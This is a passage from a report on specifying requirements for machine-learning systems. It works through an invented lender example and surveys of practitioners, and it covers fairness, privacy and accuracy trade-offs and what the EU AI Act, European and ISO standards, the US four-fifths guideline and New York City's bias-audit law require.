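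Heyn and colleagues developed the method in workshops with Siemens, whose engineers wanted to detect arcs (electrical discharges that can start fires). The diagram showed that the equipment connected to a circuit affects both the current and the arc. The researchers therefore collected data with varying electrical loads and gave the model the frequencies in the current as an extra input. The new model averaged 88.9% accuracy over ten training runs, compared with 82.2% for a model trained on the engineers' earlier data. Both were tested on a kind of load that neither had seen.

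The paper reports that sensitivity rose from 78.9% to 88.7% while specificity fell from 92.5% to 89.3%, and concludes that the new model misses fewer arcs but raises more false alarms. Its other figures suggest the opposite. The test data had three cases without an arc for every case with one. With that mix, an accuracy of 82.2% is possible only if the 78.9% applies to the cases without an arc:

$$0.75 \times 0.789 + 0.25 \times 0.925 \approx 0.823$$

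The reported F1 score, another measure of accuracy, also fits this reading. If the two labels are swapped, false alarms fell from 21.1% to 11.3%, but missed arcs, the more dangerous error, rose from 7.5% to 10.7%.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the diagram. Arcs made up about 29% of the new data, compared with 18% of the old, and an engineer might also have thought of varying the load without a diagram.

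Teams can also derive runtime monitors from a causal diagram. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects cooling faults in motors. The system's diagram implies that vibration and room temperature are unrelated. If a monitor finds that they have started to rise and fall together, the diagram's assumptions may no longer hold. The researchers proposed this monitor but did not measure how well it works.

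### Requirements for the people who label data

Peng and colleagues' method, DARS, uses two documents to record decisions about labelling images, such as whether a person pushing a scooter counts as a pedestrian. The first, a negotiation card, covers the purpose of the data, the mix of cases, privacy, tools, quality checks and who may change the rules. The second gives each labelling rule a trigger, a context, a required action, a reason and an acceptance test. In their example, an annotator must ignore a reflection in a shop window because a car might otherwise brake for it.

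The lender could write a requirement in the same form for clerks who label payslips: "When a payslip includes a one-off bonus, the clerk shall record the bonus separately from regular pay." The clerk separates the bonus because it does not show what the applicant will earn next month. The acceptance test could require two clerks, labeling the same 300 payslips independently, to agree on at least 295.

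The card in Peng and colleagues' example requires annotators to find more than 99% of road users, and auditors to check 10% of the work every week. With 1,000 images a week, the audit covers 100. As with the lender's payslips, to show 99% with 95% confidence, those images would need to contain at least 299 road users, and the annotators would need to have missed none. The card gives no confidence level, so the two companies could still disagree about whether a batch passed.

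Peng and colleagues checked DARS against 18 known types of labelling error with 44 root causes. They judged that the card addresses 29 of the causes and the labelling rules address 18. Car companies have given informal positive feedback, but the researchers have not yet deployed DARS or counted errors with and without it.

### Starting from failures

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL, a framework that starts from a system's failures. REAL uses KAOS, a type of goal model that also includes obstacles, which are conditions that prevent the system from meeting a goal. The team tests the system in many situations and discards failures that occur outside the conditions the system was designed for. The team then groups the other failures into obstacles, decides whether to change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement, and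 tests again.

They tried this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The first version consistently failed to detect children well enough to brake. They then tested several changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detection model | Detection score rose 17%, but processing took 28% longer and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Train on 1,000 more labelled examples of children | Collisions in previously failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
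| Train on 50 labelled examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Brake partially at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | The car hit a child in 2 of 25 runs, compared with every run before |

With two collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence. The extra examples of children also came from the simulator used for the tests, whereas the original model was trained on photographs, so some of the improvement may come from learning the simulator's graphics.

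Bennaceur and colleagues chose the goals and changes themselves, without involving drivers, pedestrians or outside engineers. They did not compare REAL with another way of setting requirements, and they leave fairness and privacy to future work. The experiment shows that the steps can be carried out and that the changes helped in simulation, but not that a team using REAL would choose better changes than one that simply tested its system and fixed the faults.

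### A goal-to-criterion example

The lender could apply REAL to the goal "We should not lend to people who cannot afford it." The figures here are invented.

1. The team breaks the goal down. The lender meets it if the model flags everyone who cannot afford the repayments and a loan officer refuses or reduces each flagged loan. This assumes that the lender knows about all the applicant's debts.
2. The team defines "cannot afford" as falling more than 90 days behind within 12 months.
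3. It studies 200 borrowers who fell that far behind although the lender had approved their loans.
4. It groups these failures by cause and decides what to change:

| Borrowers | Obstacle | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | They had recent loans from other lenders that their credit files did not show | System: check applicants' bank records for other loans |
| 50 | They had seasonal jobs, but the model saw only one month's pay | Data and model: use 12 months' pay |
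| 60 | They lost their jobs or fell ill after getting the loan | Requirement: accept a small rate of failure and offer payment breaks |

5. It writes the fit criterion:

> At most 3% of borrowers approved under the new process shall fall more than 90 days behind within 12 months. For borrowers with seasonal jobs, the limit is 6%. After 12 months, the engineers shall check 1,000 borrowers chosen at random, and another 300 chosen at random from those with seasonal jobs. The process passes if at most 20 of the 1,000 and at most 10 of the 300 have fallen that far behind. Until it passes, the lender shall approve no more than 5,000 loans under it.

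If the process passes, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that each rate is within its limit. The check covers only approved loans, so the lender will see every outcome it needs.

The failures revealed a false assumption, a gap in the data and a goal that nobody could meet in full, but they could not determine the 3% and 6% limits. The lender has to choose those by weighing the harm to borrowers who fall behind against the benefit to those who would have repaid. It could meet both limits by refusing nearly everyone, so it also needs its earlier requirement to wrongly refuse at most 12% of good borrowers.

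### When requirements conflict

Requirements for different qualities can conflict, just as different definitions of fairness can. Private training can make a model less accurate for small groups, because it adds the same amount of noise whatever the size of the group. Suppose a batch contains 980 salaried borrowers and 20 fishermen, and each record can push the model by at most one unit. If everyone in a group pushes in the same direction, the salaried borrowers contribute up to 980 units and the fishermen up to 20. Noise of about 10 units is then about 1% of the salaried borrowers' maximum contribution and half of the fishermen's.

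Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov demonstrated the effect in 2019 with handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 to 500 and left thousands of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s, but a model trained with differential privacy recognised only 77%. The private model still recognised 98% of the 2s.

Noise can also make fairness harder to check. The lender could achieve $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people to the published number of good borrowers it refused in each group. This changes the refusal rate by about 0.14 percentage points in a group of 10,000 good borrowers, but by about 14 points in a group of 100, so nobody could use the smaller group's published figure to check a three-point tolerance.

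Explanations can leak training data. The most direct way is to explain a refusal by describing a similar past borrower, which reveals part of that person's record. A less obvious way is to report how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. In a common type of model, this sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of repayment. The model gave Anna, the past borrower, a 97% chance of repaying, so her $p(1-p)$ is 0.029, compared with 0.09 for similar people at 90%. Even if the lender kept the probabilities secret, an attacker could notice that Anna's sensitivities were about a third as large and guess that she had been a customer.

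Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested such attacks in 2021 and found that sensitivity-based explanations can leak significant information about who was in the training data. The lender can reduce this risk by naming the main factors without exact figures. If it trained the model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers explanations computed from the model alone, but not those that use past borrowers' records again, which the lender has to count against its privacy budget.

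Fairness can reduce accuracy or profit, as it did for the simulated lender in Hardt and colleagues' study. But Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported in 2021 that the loss was negligible in several public-policy projects where agencies had to choose a limited number of people or cases to act on.

The cost depends largely on how much the chance of repayment differs among applicants near the cut-off. Suppose the lender can afford 1,000 loans and has to replace 30 approved applicants with 30 from another group to meet its fairness requirement. If the original 30 each have a 91% chance of repaying and their replacements have a 90% chance, the lender expects 0.3 fewer repaid loans. If the replacements have only a 60% chance, it expects 9.3 fewer. The lender can estimate this cost from its own data before deciding whether it has a serious conflict.

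### Writing down a compromise

One way to settle a conflict is to set hard limits first and then optimise what is left. The lender could choose the model $\theta$ that solves

$$\max_\theta\ \text{profit}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon(\theta) \le 2,\quad \text{refused}(\theta) \le 12\%,\quad \text{gap}(\theta) \le 3 \text{ points}$$

Here "refused" is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, and "gap" is the largest difference in that share between groups. The lender could instead combine everything into one score, for example by subtracting €10,000 from the profit for each point of the gap. But then a large enough profit could offset any gap. Hard limits prevent this, so they suit legal duties and serious harms.

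Sometimes nobody can agree on a single objective. The engineers can then present the best compromises and let an accountable person choose. The figures in this table are invented, and the last two columns are upper 95% confidence limits:

| Model | $\varepsilon$ | Good borrowers refused | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| B | 2 | 10.5% | 2.5 points |
| C | 2 | 11.5% | 1.5 points |
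| D | 2 | 11.8% | 2.7 points |
| E | 1 | 13.5% | 3.5 points |

A breaks the privacy limit, and E breaks both of the others. D meets every limit, but B is just as private and better on the other two measures, so nobody has a reason to choose D. That leaves B and C. Choosing C means accepting up to ten more wrong refusals per 1,000 good borrowers in return for a limit on the gap that is one point lower. Statistics cannot settle whether this is worthwhile, so the requirement should specify who decides:

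> The engineers shall reject every model that breaks a hard limit. They shall also reject a model if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The head of lending shall choose from the rest and publish the reason. The engineers shall then test the chosen model on data not used in the selection, and the lender shall release it only if it meets every limit again.

If no model meets the limits, the head of lending can raise one of them, but the engineers should first look for a change that makes the limits easier to meet together. In Heyn and colleagues' experiment, adding the frequencies to the model trained on varied loads reduced one error rate from 13.7% to 11.3% and the other from 12.3% to 10.7%. Moving the cut-off could have reduced either rate only by increasing the other.

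## What do developers do about these requirements in practice?

Most of what researchers know about how developers handle these requirements comes from asking developers. The 2023 study by Habibullah and colleagues is a useful baseline. They interviewed ten people between December 2020 and February 2021 and ran an online survey that closed in April 2022. ChatGPT was released that November, so the answers describe machine learning before language models were widely used.

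The ten interviewees worked on products such as medical software, email, cloud services and vehicles, and six of them were in Sweden. Forty-two people answered the survey, and Habibullah and colleagues could use up to 30 of the responses. Half of those 30 people worked in Sweden. Twelve described themselves as academics, ten as working in industry and eight as both, so "practitioner" here includes university researchers who build machine-learning systems.

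### Which qualities developers consider important

Respondents rated 25 non-functional requirements (NFRs) from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the average ratings for seven of them:

| Quality | Industry | Academia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Reliability | 4.67 | 4.17 | 4.38 |
| Security | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.25 |
| Privacy | 3.56 | 3.08 | 4.25 |
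| Explainability | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.13 |
| Transparency | 3.22 | 3.33 | 4.38 |
| Fairness | 3.11 | 3.67 | 4.38 |

People in industry gave fairness the lowest average rating of all 25 qualities and transparency the second lowest. People who worked in both settings rated these two near the top. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that a mix of theory and field experience may make people more worried about opaque models, but they are not sure.

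The groups are small, and only nine industrial respondents rated the qualities. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between industry and academia on fairness about one time in five. It would produce a gap as large as the one between industry and the mixed group only about one time in 100. But 25 qualities and three pairs of groups make 75 comparisons, so chance could easily produce a gap that size in at least one of them.

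The survey's wording may also have affected the ratings. It defined accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions, but defined fairness circularly, as "the ability of a system to operate in a fair and unbiased manner". Its strict definition of privacy required that nobody who sees an algorithm's output be able to tell whether a particular person's data went into it. Some of the four respondents who rated privacy as not important may have been thinking only of this protection against membership inference.

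A low rating can also mean that people take a quality for granted. One interviewee in medical software thought ethics was perhaps less important because it was "so in the center already".

### Model, system or data

Eight of the ten interviewees said they define non-functional requirements over the model, four over the whole system and two over the data. In the survey, by contrast, 21 of the 29 respondents chose the whole system, five the model and three the data.

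Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Interviewees could name several parts, while the survey counted one answer per person. A respondent who wrote requirements for every part may well have chosen "whole system". One respondent commented that people should write requirements for all parts.

Few people in either group chose the data, although Vogelsang and Borg had called for data requirements in 2019. Habibullah and colleagues barely explain this, but one respondent wrote that NFRs made sense for a model but were "hard to do for data". Similarly, engineers of safety-critical systems told Heyn and colleagues that they did not know how much darkness or rain their training data should show.

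### What developers say they cannot measure

All ten interviewees said that they measure non-functional requirements or need to. They could name measures for accuracy, such as precision and recall, and for response time. They had more trouble with fairness, explainability, usability and adaptability, which some said were impossible to quantify. A vehicle safety expert knew of no measure for the safety of a machine-learning component.

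Enough fairness measures exist, but they conflict, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Developers who say that nobody can quantify fairness may mean that nobody has chosen a measure for them.

Developers also have nothing to compare a result with. Of 25 survey respondents, 19 agreed that missing baselines make non-functional requirements hard to measure. A lender that finds a three-point gap in refusal rates has the same problem if it doesn't know what gap other lenders have or what gap its own loan officers produced before.

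When the researchers asked how teams record their measurements, several interviewees struggled to answer. Others mentioned checklists, scripts and a tool that links each requirement to its tests. One thought his team should write software to measure its non-functional requirements, but said they had not done it.

These problems do not affect every project. Of 29 respondents, 22 found it hard to define NFRs in at least some of their projects, but only ten found it hard in half or more. The seven who never had difficulty may have been good at it, or may never have tried to write a precise requirement. More respondents agreed that customers' lack of awareness of NFRs was a challenge (20 of 26) than said the same of engineers (16 of 26).

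### What researchers study

Reviews of research papers cover far more material than these interviews, but they mostly show what researchers write about. *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2025) sorts the NFRs found in 130 papers into six classes. Privacy and security fall under "resiliency", explainability and transparency under "usability", and fairness under "sustainability", along with energy consumption.

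Accuracy appears in 104 of the papers, fairness in 34, security in 33, explainability in 15, privacy in nine and transparency in eight. Reliability appears in only 15, although it tied with accuracy for the highest rating among Habibullah and colleagues' industrial respondents. None of the fairness papers fell under finance, and most dealt with no particular industry, so a lender would have to work out how their results apply to loans.

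De Martino and Palomba first searched for papers that used the term "non-functional requirement" together with a term for AI, which gave 3,054 results but only 11 of their final 130 papers. They found 91 others by going through leading conferences and journals by hand. Only two of the 130 came from the main requirements engineering conference. Most researchers who work on fairness or robustness evidently don't describe their subject as requirements, so a requirements engineer who searched for the usual terms would miss most of the relevant work.

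Definitions are unsettled even within the review. De Martino and Palomba count 31 NFRs, but their table of definitions contains 29. In the table, they define "imperceptibility" as producing outputs that nobody could tell from a human's, but in the text they describe it as fitting into a user's work without disruption.

The review also lists 26 challenges. These include finding out which qualities conflict in a given setting and deciding which should take priority. Developers also need ways to measure how much accuracy or privacy is lost when a system is made fairer, and they lack good test datasets with enough information about minorities. Twelve papers discuss setting priorities among non-functional requirements, but only two discuss preserving privacy. The review does not cover language models.

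Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, mapped 126 studies published up to July 2023, the earliest from 2017. They grouped the reported difficulties into 27 challenges, of which the most prevalent were specification, explainability and the gap between machine-learning engineers and users. When specifying requirements, for example, teams may have to write them before any data exist, and a small change to one can alter many others. Researchers also disagree about what "explainability" means, and many explanation methods suit the developers who built them better than the people who receive the explanations.

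Habiba and colleagues also classified the studies by type of research, and a study could count as more than one type. Seventy-four proposed a solution, but only 22 of those also evaluated practice, for example by applying a technique in a real setting. Thirty studies offered new ways to specify requirements, and eight new ways to validate them. Of the 126 studies, university researchers wrote 88 without an industry partner.

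The mapping agrees with the earlier interviews partly because it includes them. Habiba and colleagues cite Vogelsang and Borg on the difficulty of explaining performance measures to customers, and Habibullah and colleagues on missing baselines. Treating the mapping as separate confirmation of those findings would count the same few interviews twice.

### What developers say about fairness

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, for an average of 45 minutes each. Twenty had five years' experience or less. The invitations did not mention fairness, which reduced the risk of attracting only people who already cared about it.

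Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model is fair "if accuracy is greater than 80%". A model could pass that test and still be wrong about most applicants from a small group.

When participants did not know the concept, the interviewers gave them a definition and an example of discrimination. After this explanation, the participant who had proposed the 80% test gave better-informed answers, but these may partly repeat what the interviewers had said. The answers participants gave before any prompting are therefore better evidence of the knowledge developers bring to their work.

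Twelve of the 26 defined fairness in terms of good, balanced data, ten in terms of how the model behaves and four in terms of ethics and procedure. Some gave more than one definition. To make their systems fairer, teams mostly inspected, cleaned, balanced or added to their data, though inconsistently. From the thirteenth interview onwards, nobody reported using a formal technique. Balanced data can help, but the lender could train its model on equal numbers of women and men and still refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

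Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often give fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. They also found gaps in how teams document fairness requirements, and differences in how stakeholders interpret them. They cite several earlier studies in which teams put business goals ahead of fairness, including a 2024 survey of 117 people. Developers' admissions that they postpone fairness are among the more credible findings about practice, because developers have a reason to exaggerate how much attention they pay to it.

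The study cannot compare countries because it has only about one participant from each. Its list of challenges is probably incomplete, since the last interview added a new one. That participant's team had trouble with AI-generated images, a problem it had not known about at the start. The interviewers checked their understanding during the interviews, but no participant agreed to further contact, so none could review the conclusions.

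### What organisations publish about fairness

The same three researchers examined the advice available to developers outside academic journals. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, ran four Google searches in July 2025 and took the top 100 results from each. They kept 65 documents, such as guidelines, reports and blog posts, and extracted 686 passages:

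| Subject | Passages |
|---|---|
| Causes of unfairness | 231 |
| Ways of managing fairness requirements | 202 |
| Consequences of unfairness | 175 |
| Definitions of fairness | 78 |

Only 11% of the passages define fairness, while 59% describe the causes or effects of unfairness. This imbalance is partly due to the searches, because one of the four was specifically for causes and another was for effects.

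Most of the definitions call for non-discrimination and equal treatment, which would leave the lender to choose the groups, the measure and the tolerance. A few are more exact, including the usual definition of equal opportunity.

The practical advice is mostly about training models and reducing bias, monitoring systems, and handling data. Nguyen and colleagues counted some passages generously. One they classed as fairness monitoring recommends keeping automatic system logs for a set period and doesn't mention fairness. The review shows what advice developers can find, but has no evidence on how many follow it.

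### How far the studies agree

Interviewees reported unclear definitions and poor documentation to both Habibullah and colleagues and Boufaied and colleagues. The two teams recruited different people about four years apart, which makes the agreement somewhat more convincing. The agent developers who said that their prompt often serves as the main requirements document are another separate sample. The complaint about missing baselines has narrower support because it comes mainly from Habibullah and colleagues' survey.

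The studies seem to disagree about how often people define requirements through data. Only three of Habibullah and colleagues' 29 survey respondents chose data as the place to define NFRs, whereas nearly half of Boufaied and colleagues' participants defined fairness through data. One study asked about NFRs in general and the other about fairness, which could explain some of the difference. Teams can also work on data without writing requirements for it. For example, a team can add records from an underrepresented region without stating what share of the records should come from there, so an auditor would have no target to check the data against.

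The findings also differ on explainability. It is among the most prevalent challenges in Habiba and colleagues' mapping, but three of Habibullah and colleagues' respondents rated it as not important, and its average rating in industry was among the lowest. This may be because researchers can write many papers about a difficult problem even if it delays few projects. The importance of explanations also depends on the product. A lender has to justify refusals to applicants, while users may rarely ask the developer of an email filter for an explanation.

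### The missing evidence

All the interview and survey studies rely on small samples of people recruited through contacts, referrals and social media, so they cannot show how common a problem is. They also record what people say about their work, not what they do. For example, two developers may both say they document fairness requirements when one has a threshold for each group and the other has a sentence asking the team to avoid bias.

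None of these studies inspected the requirements documents of real projects or compared the quality of requirements with how the finished systems performed. The closest evidence is the study of the coffee-ordering agent, which compared the criteria for release with the defects people found, but it covered only one system. One paper in De Martino and Palomba's review measured bias in models from Kaggle, a website where people share models and datasets, but those measurements don't show what anyone had required of the models.

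Researchers could collect requirements documents from many projects, check whether each document specifies a measure, a threshold and a target population, and follow the systems after release. Suppose 40% of projects with vague requirements have a serious failure within a year, compared with 20% of projects with precise ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 79 projects of each kind.

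Even then, they could not be sure the requirements made the difference, because a well-run team may both write better requirements and build better systems. A company with enough similar projects could separate the two effects by giving a requirements template to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing the failures of the two groups' systems.

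## What do laws and standards require, and do they say how much is enough?

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, but a lender that builds its own model is both.

Article 10 requires the provider to record where its data came from, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate" measures against any it finds. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The lender would struggle to defend test data that contain only people it once gave loans to. But the article doesn't specify how many self-employed applicants are sufficient, which bias metric to use, or how large a gap needs correcting.

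Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers. If the lender buys its model, the supplier must provide instructions that state the model's purpose, its tested accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Loan officers must be able to interpret the output, but the article sets no test for this. Article 13 doesn't cover refused applicants, but Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

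Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must declare the model's accuracy and the metrics used to calculate it, but a lender could declare 87% accuracy without showing that 87% is enough. The article also names types of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors, but does not specify how capable an attacker the system must withstand.

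Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to the fit criteria that requirements engineers want. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. The lender must therefore set thresholds before testing, but it chooses them itself. It also does its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, so no outside body has to approve a limit of 12% on wrongly refused borrowers before release. If another lender chose 30%, a regulator would have to argue that this was not appropriate to the system's purpose.

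*Standardised bias?* argues that the Act in effect outsources difficult normative questions, such as how to assess and reduce bias, to standards bodies.

### When the duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). As of December 2026, the timetable is:

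| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with two additions from 2 December 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | Summer 2026 |
| High-risk duties for a list of uses that includes credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 10, 13 and 15 therefore don't yet bind the lender. They may not bind it in 2027 either, because a system already in use on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. The omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a change in design. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could avoid the duties for years by releasing its model early.

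The European Parliament and Council gave the lateness of the technical standards as one reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

### The European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that sets out a way to meet a law. The Commission reviews each one and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The lender may use another method, but then has to show that it meets those requirements.

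The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a final vote if a draft did well in public consultation.

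One harmonised standard, EN 18286, has been completed. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers quality management under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which concerns how a provider organises its work, and sets no limits on a model's errors. It is also of limited use to a bank, because the Act treats a bank that follows the existing rules on internal governance as having met most of the quality-management duty.

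The standards that matter more for the lender's requirements are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists separate drafts on bias, datasets, transparency, cybersecurity and risk management. Public consultation on the risk-management draft ran in Germany until 11 November, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). The catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*, CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. At least one standard will therefore miss the latest target, and the Commission still has to review each standard after publication.

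In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent. If the standards end up defining "appropriate" bias testing, applicants have a strong interest in knowing who wrote them and why.

### ISO and IEEE standards

International standards provide a vocabulary for quality requirements. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends a general model of software quality to AI. Its additions include robustness (keeping results correct in all circumstances), user controllability (letting users intervene in time) and functional adaptability (learning from new data). It defines transparency as communicating "appropriate information" to stakeholders but, like the AI Act, leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. It has no separate entry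 for fairness, which it covers under the reduction of social and ethical risks.

A team can use these names as a checklist, but has to write the fit criteria itself. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 builds on a version of the general quality model that ISO replaced later that year, and Portail Qualité lists a revision of ISO/IEC 25059 as under development.

Other standards cover methods. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression models, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, was still in development in July.

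IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, comes closer to a measurable requirement, with a scale from 0 to 5 for each audience. At the lower levels, users get documents or training material. At level 3 they can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in another situation. The lender could require level 3 for its loan officers, and a tester could check whether the system provides it. But the standard doesn't determine which level a lender needs or whether the explanations are true. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, calls for developers to keep a "bias profile" that records their decisions about bias throughout a system's life.

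None of these published standards sets an acceptable error rate or gap between groups for a lender. NIST's guidance on differential privacy also leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ open. This is partly unavoidable, because a general standard has to cover film recommendations as well as loans, and a gap that hardly matters for recommendations could be serious for loans.

### The four-fifths ratio

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures that include a numerical threshold. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact), which the employer can still justify.

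Suppose an employer selects 40% of men and 30% of women. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

which is below 0.8. If there were 50 people in each group, the employer selected 20 men and 15 women. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8, so a single decision separates a suspicious result from an acceptable one.

A confidence interval shows how little such a sample reveals. For selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the approximate standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

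$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1 p_1} + \frac{1-p_2}{n_2 p_2}}$$

The same two rates give very different intervals as the groups grow:

| People in each group | Selected | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 men, 15 women | 0.75 | 0.44 to 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 400 men, 300 women | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 men, 1,500 women | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With 50 people in each group, the data are compatible with women being selected more often than men in the long run. With 1,000, the employer clearly favours men, but the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.8. The whole interval falls below 0.8 only once each group has about 3,540 people.

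Small samples also produce false alarms. If an employer's procedure selects men and women at the same true rate of 40%, and 50 of each apply, one group's measured rate will be less than four fifths of the other's about 36% of the time.

Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. A smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The ratio is therefore a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine. It also now carries less weight in federal enforcement, because a presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

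### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The employer must publish the ratios and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

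The city's rules let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This prevents some meaningless ratios but also hides the groups about which least is known. In some circumstances, an employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, so the published ratio may describe a different population from its own applicants.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study could not determine how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge this for themselves. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because most tools pass, or because employers with worse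 results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city has done little to find out whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Testing for bias with data the law protects

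Calculating any of these ratios requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not sex. The lender can therefore compare women with men under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from surnames would not avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

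Explicit consent is one possible legal ground for using special-category data, but applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse. The AI Act provides another ground, which originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. A lender that bought its model can now use the data to test it too, although the extension doesn't require anyone to test.

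The permission is an exception for cases of strict necessity, and the European Parliament and Council attached conditions to it:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The lender limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the lender documents that access.
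- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The lender records why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions make the tests in earlier sections harder to run. The ban on access by other parties could obstruct an independent audit like New York's, unless an auditor working under the lender's control doesn't count as another party. The deletion requirement is a problem because the lender has to wait 12 months to learn who repaid, and a model that passes this year may drift next year. The lender could keep anonymous totals for each group but could not use them to test a new model on the same people.

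The statistics already described make the last condition easier to meet. If the lender needs 1,100 creditworthy applicants per group to show that a gap is within five points, it can use that calculation to help explain why it needs that many records and no more.

Article 4a allows the lender to use data on ethnicity but doesn't require applicants to provide it. If 40% of applicants state their ethnicity, the lender needs about 2,750 creditworthy applicants in each group to know the ethnicity of 1,100. The result applies to all applicants only if those who answered are similar to those who didn't.

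### A fixed limit or a duty to justify one?

The three sets of rules divide the work of specification differently:

| | Who chooses the measure? | Who chooses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | Provider |
| Four-fifths guideline | Federal agencies | Federal agencies |
| New York City law | City | Nobody |

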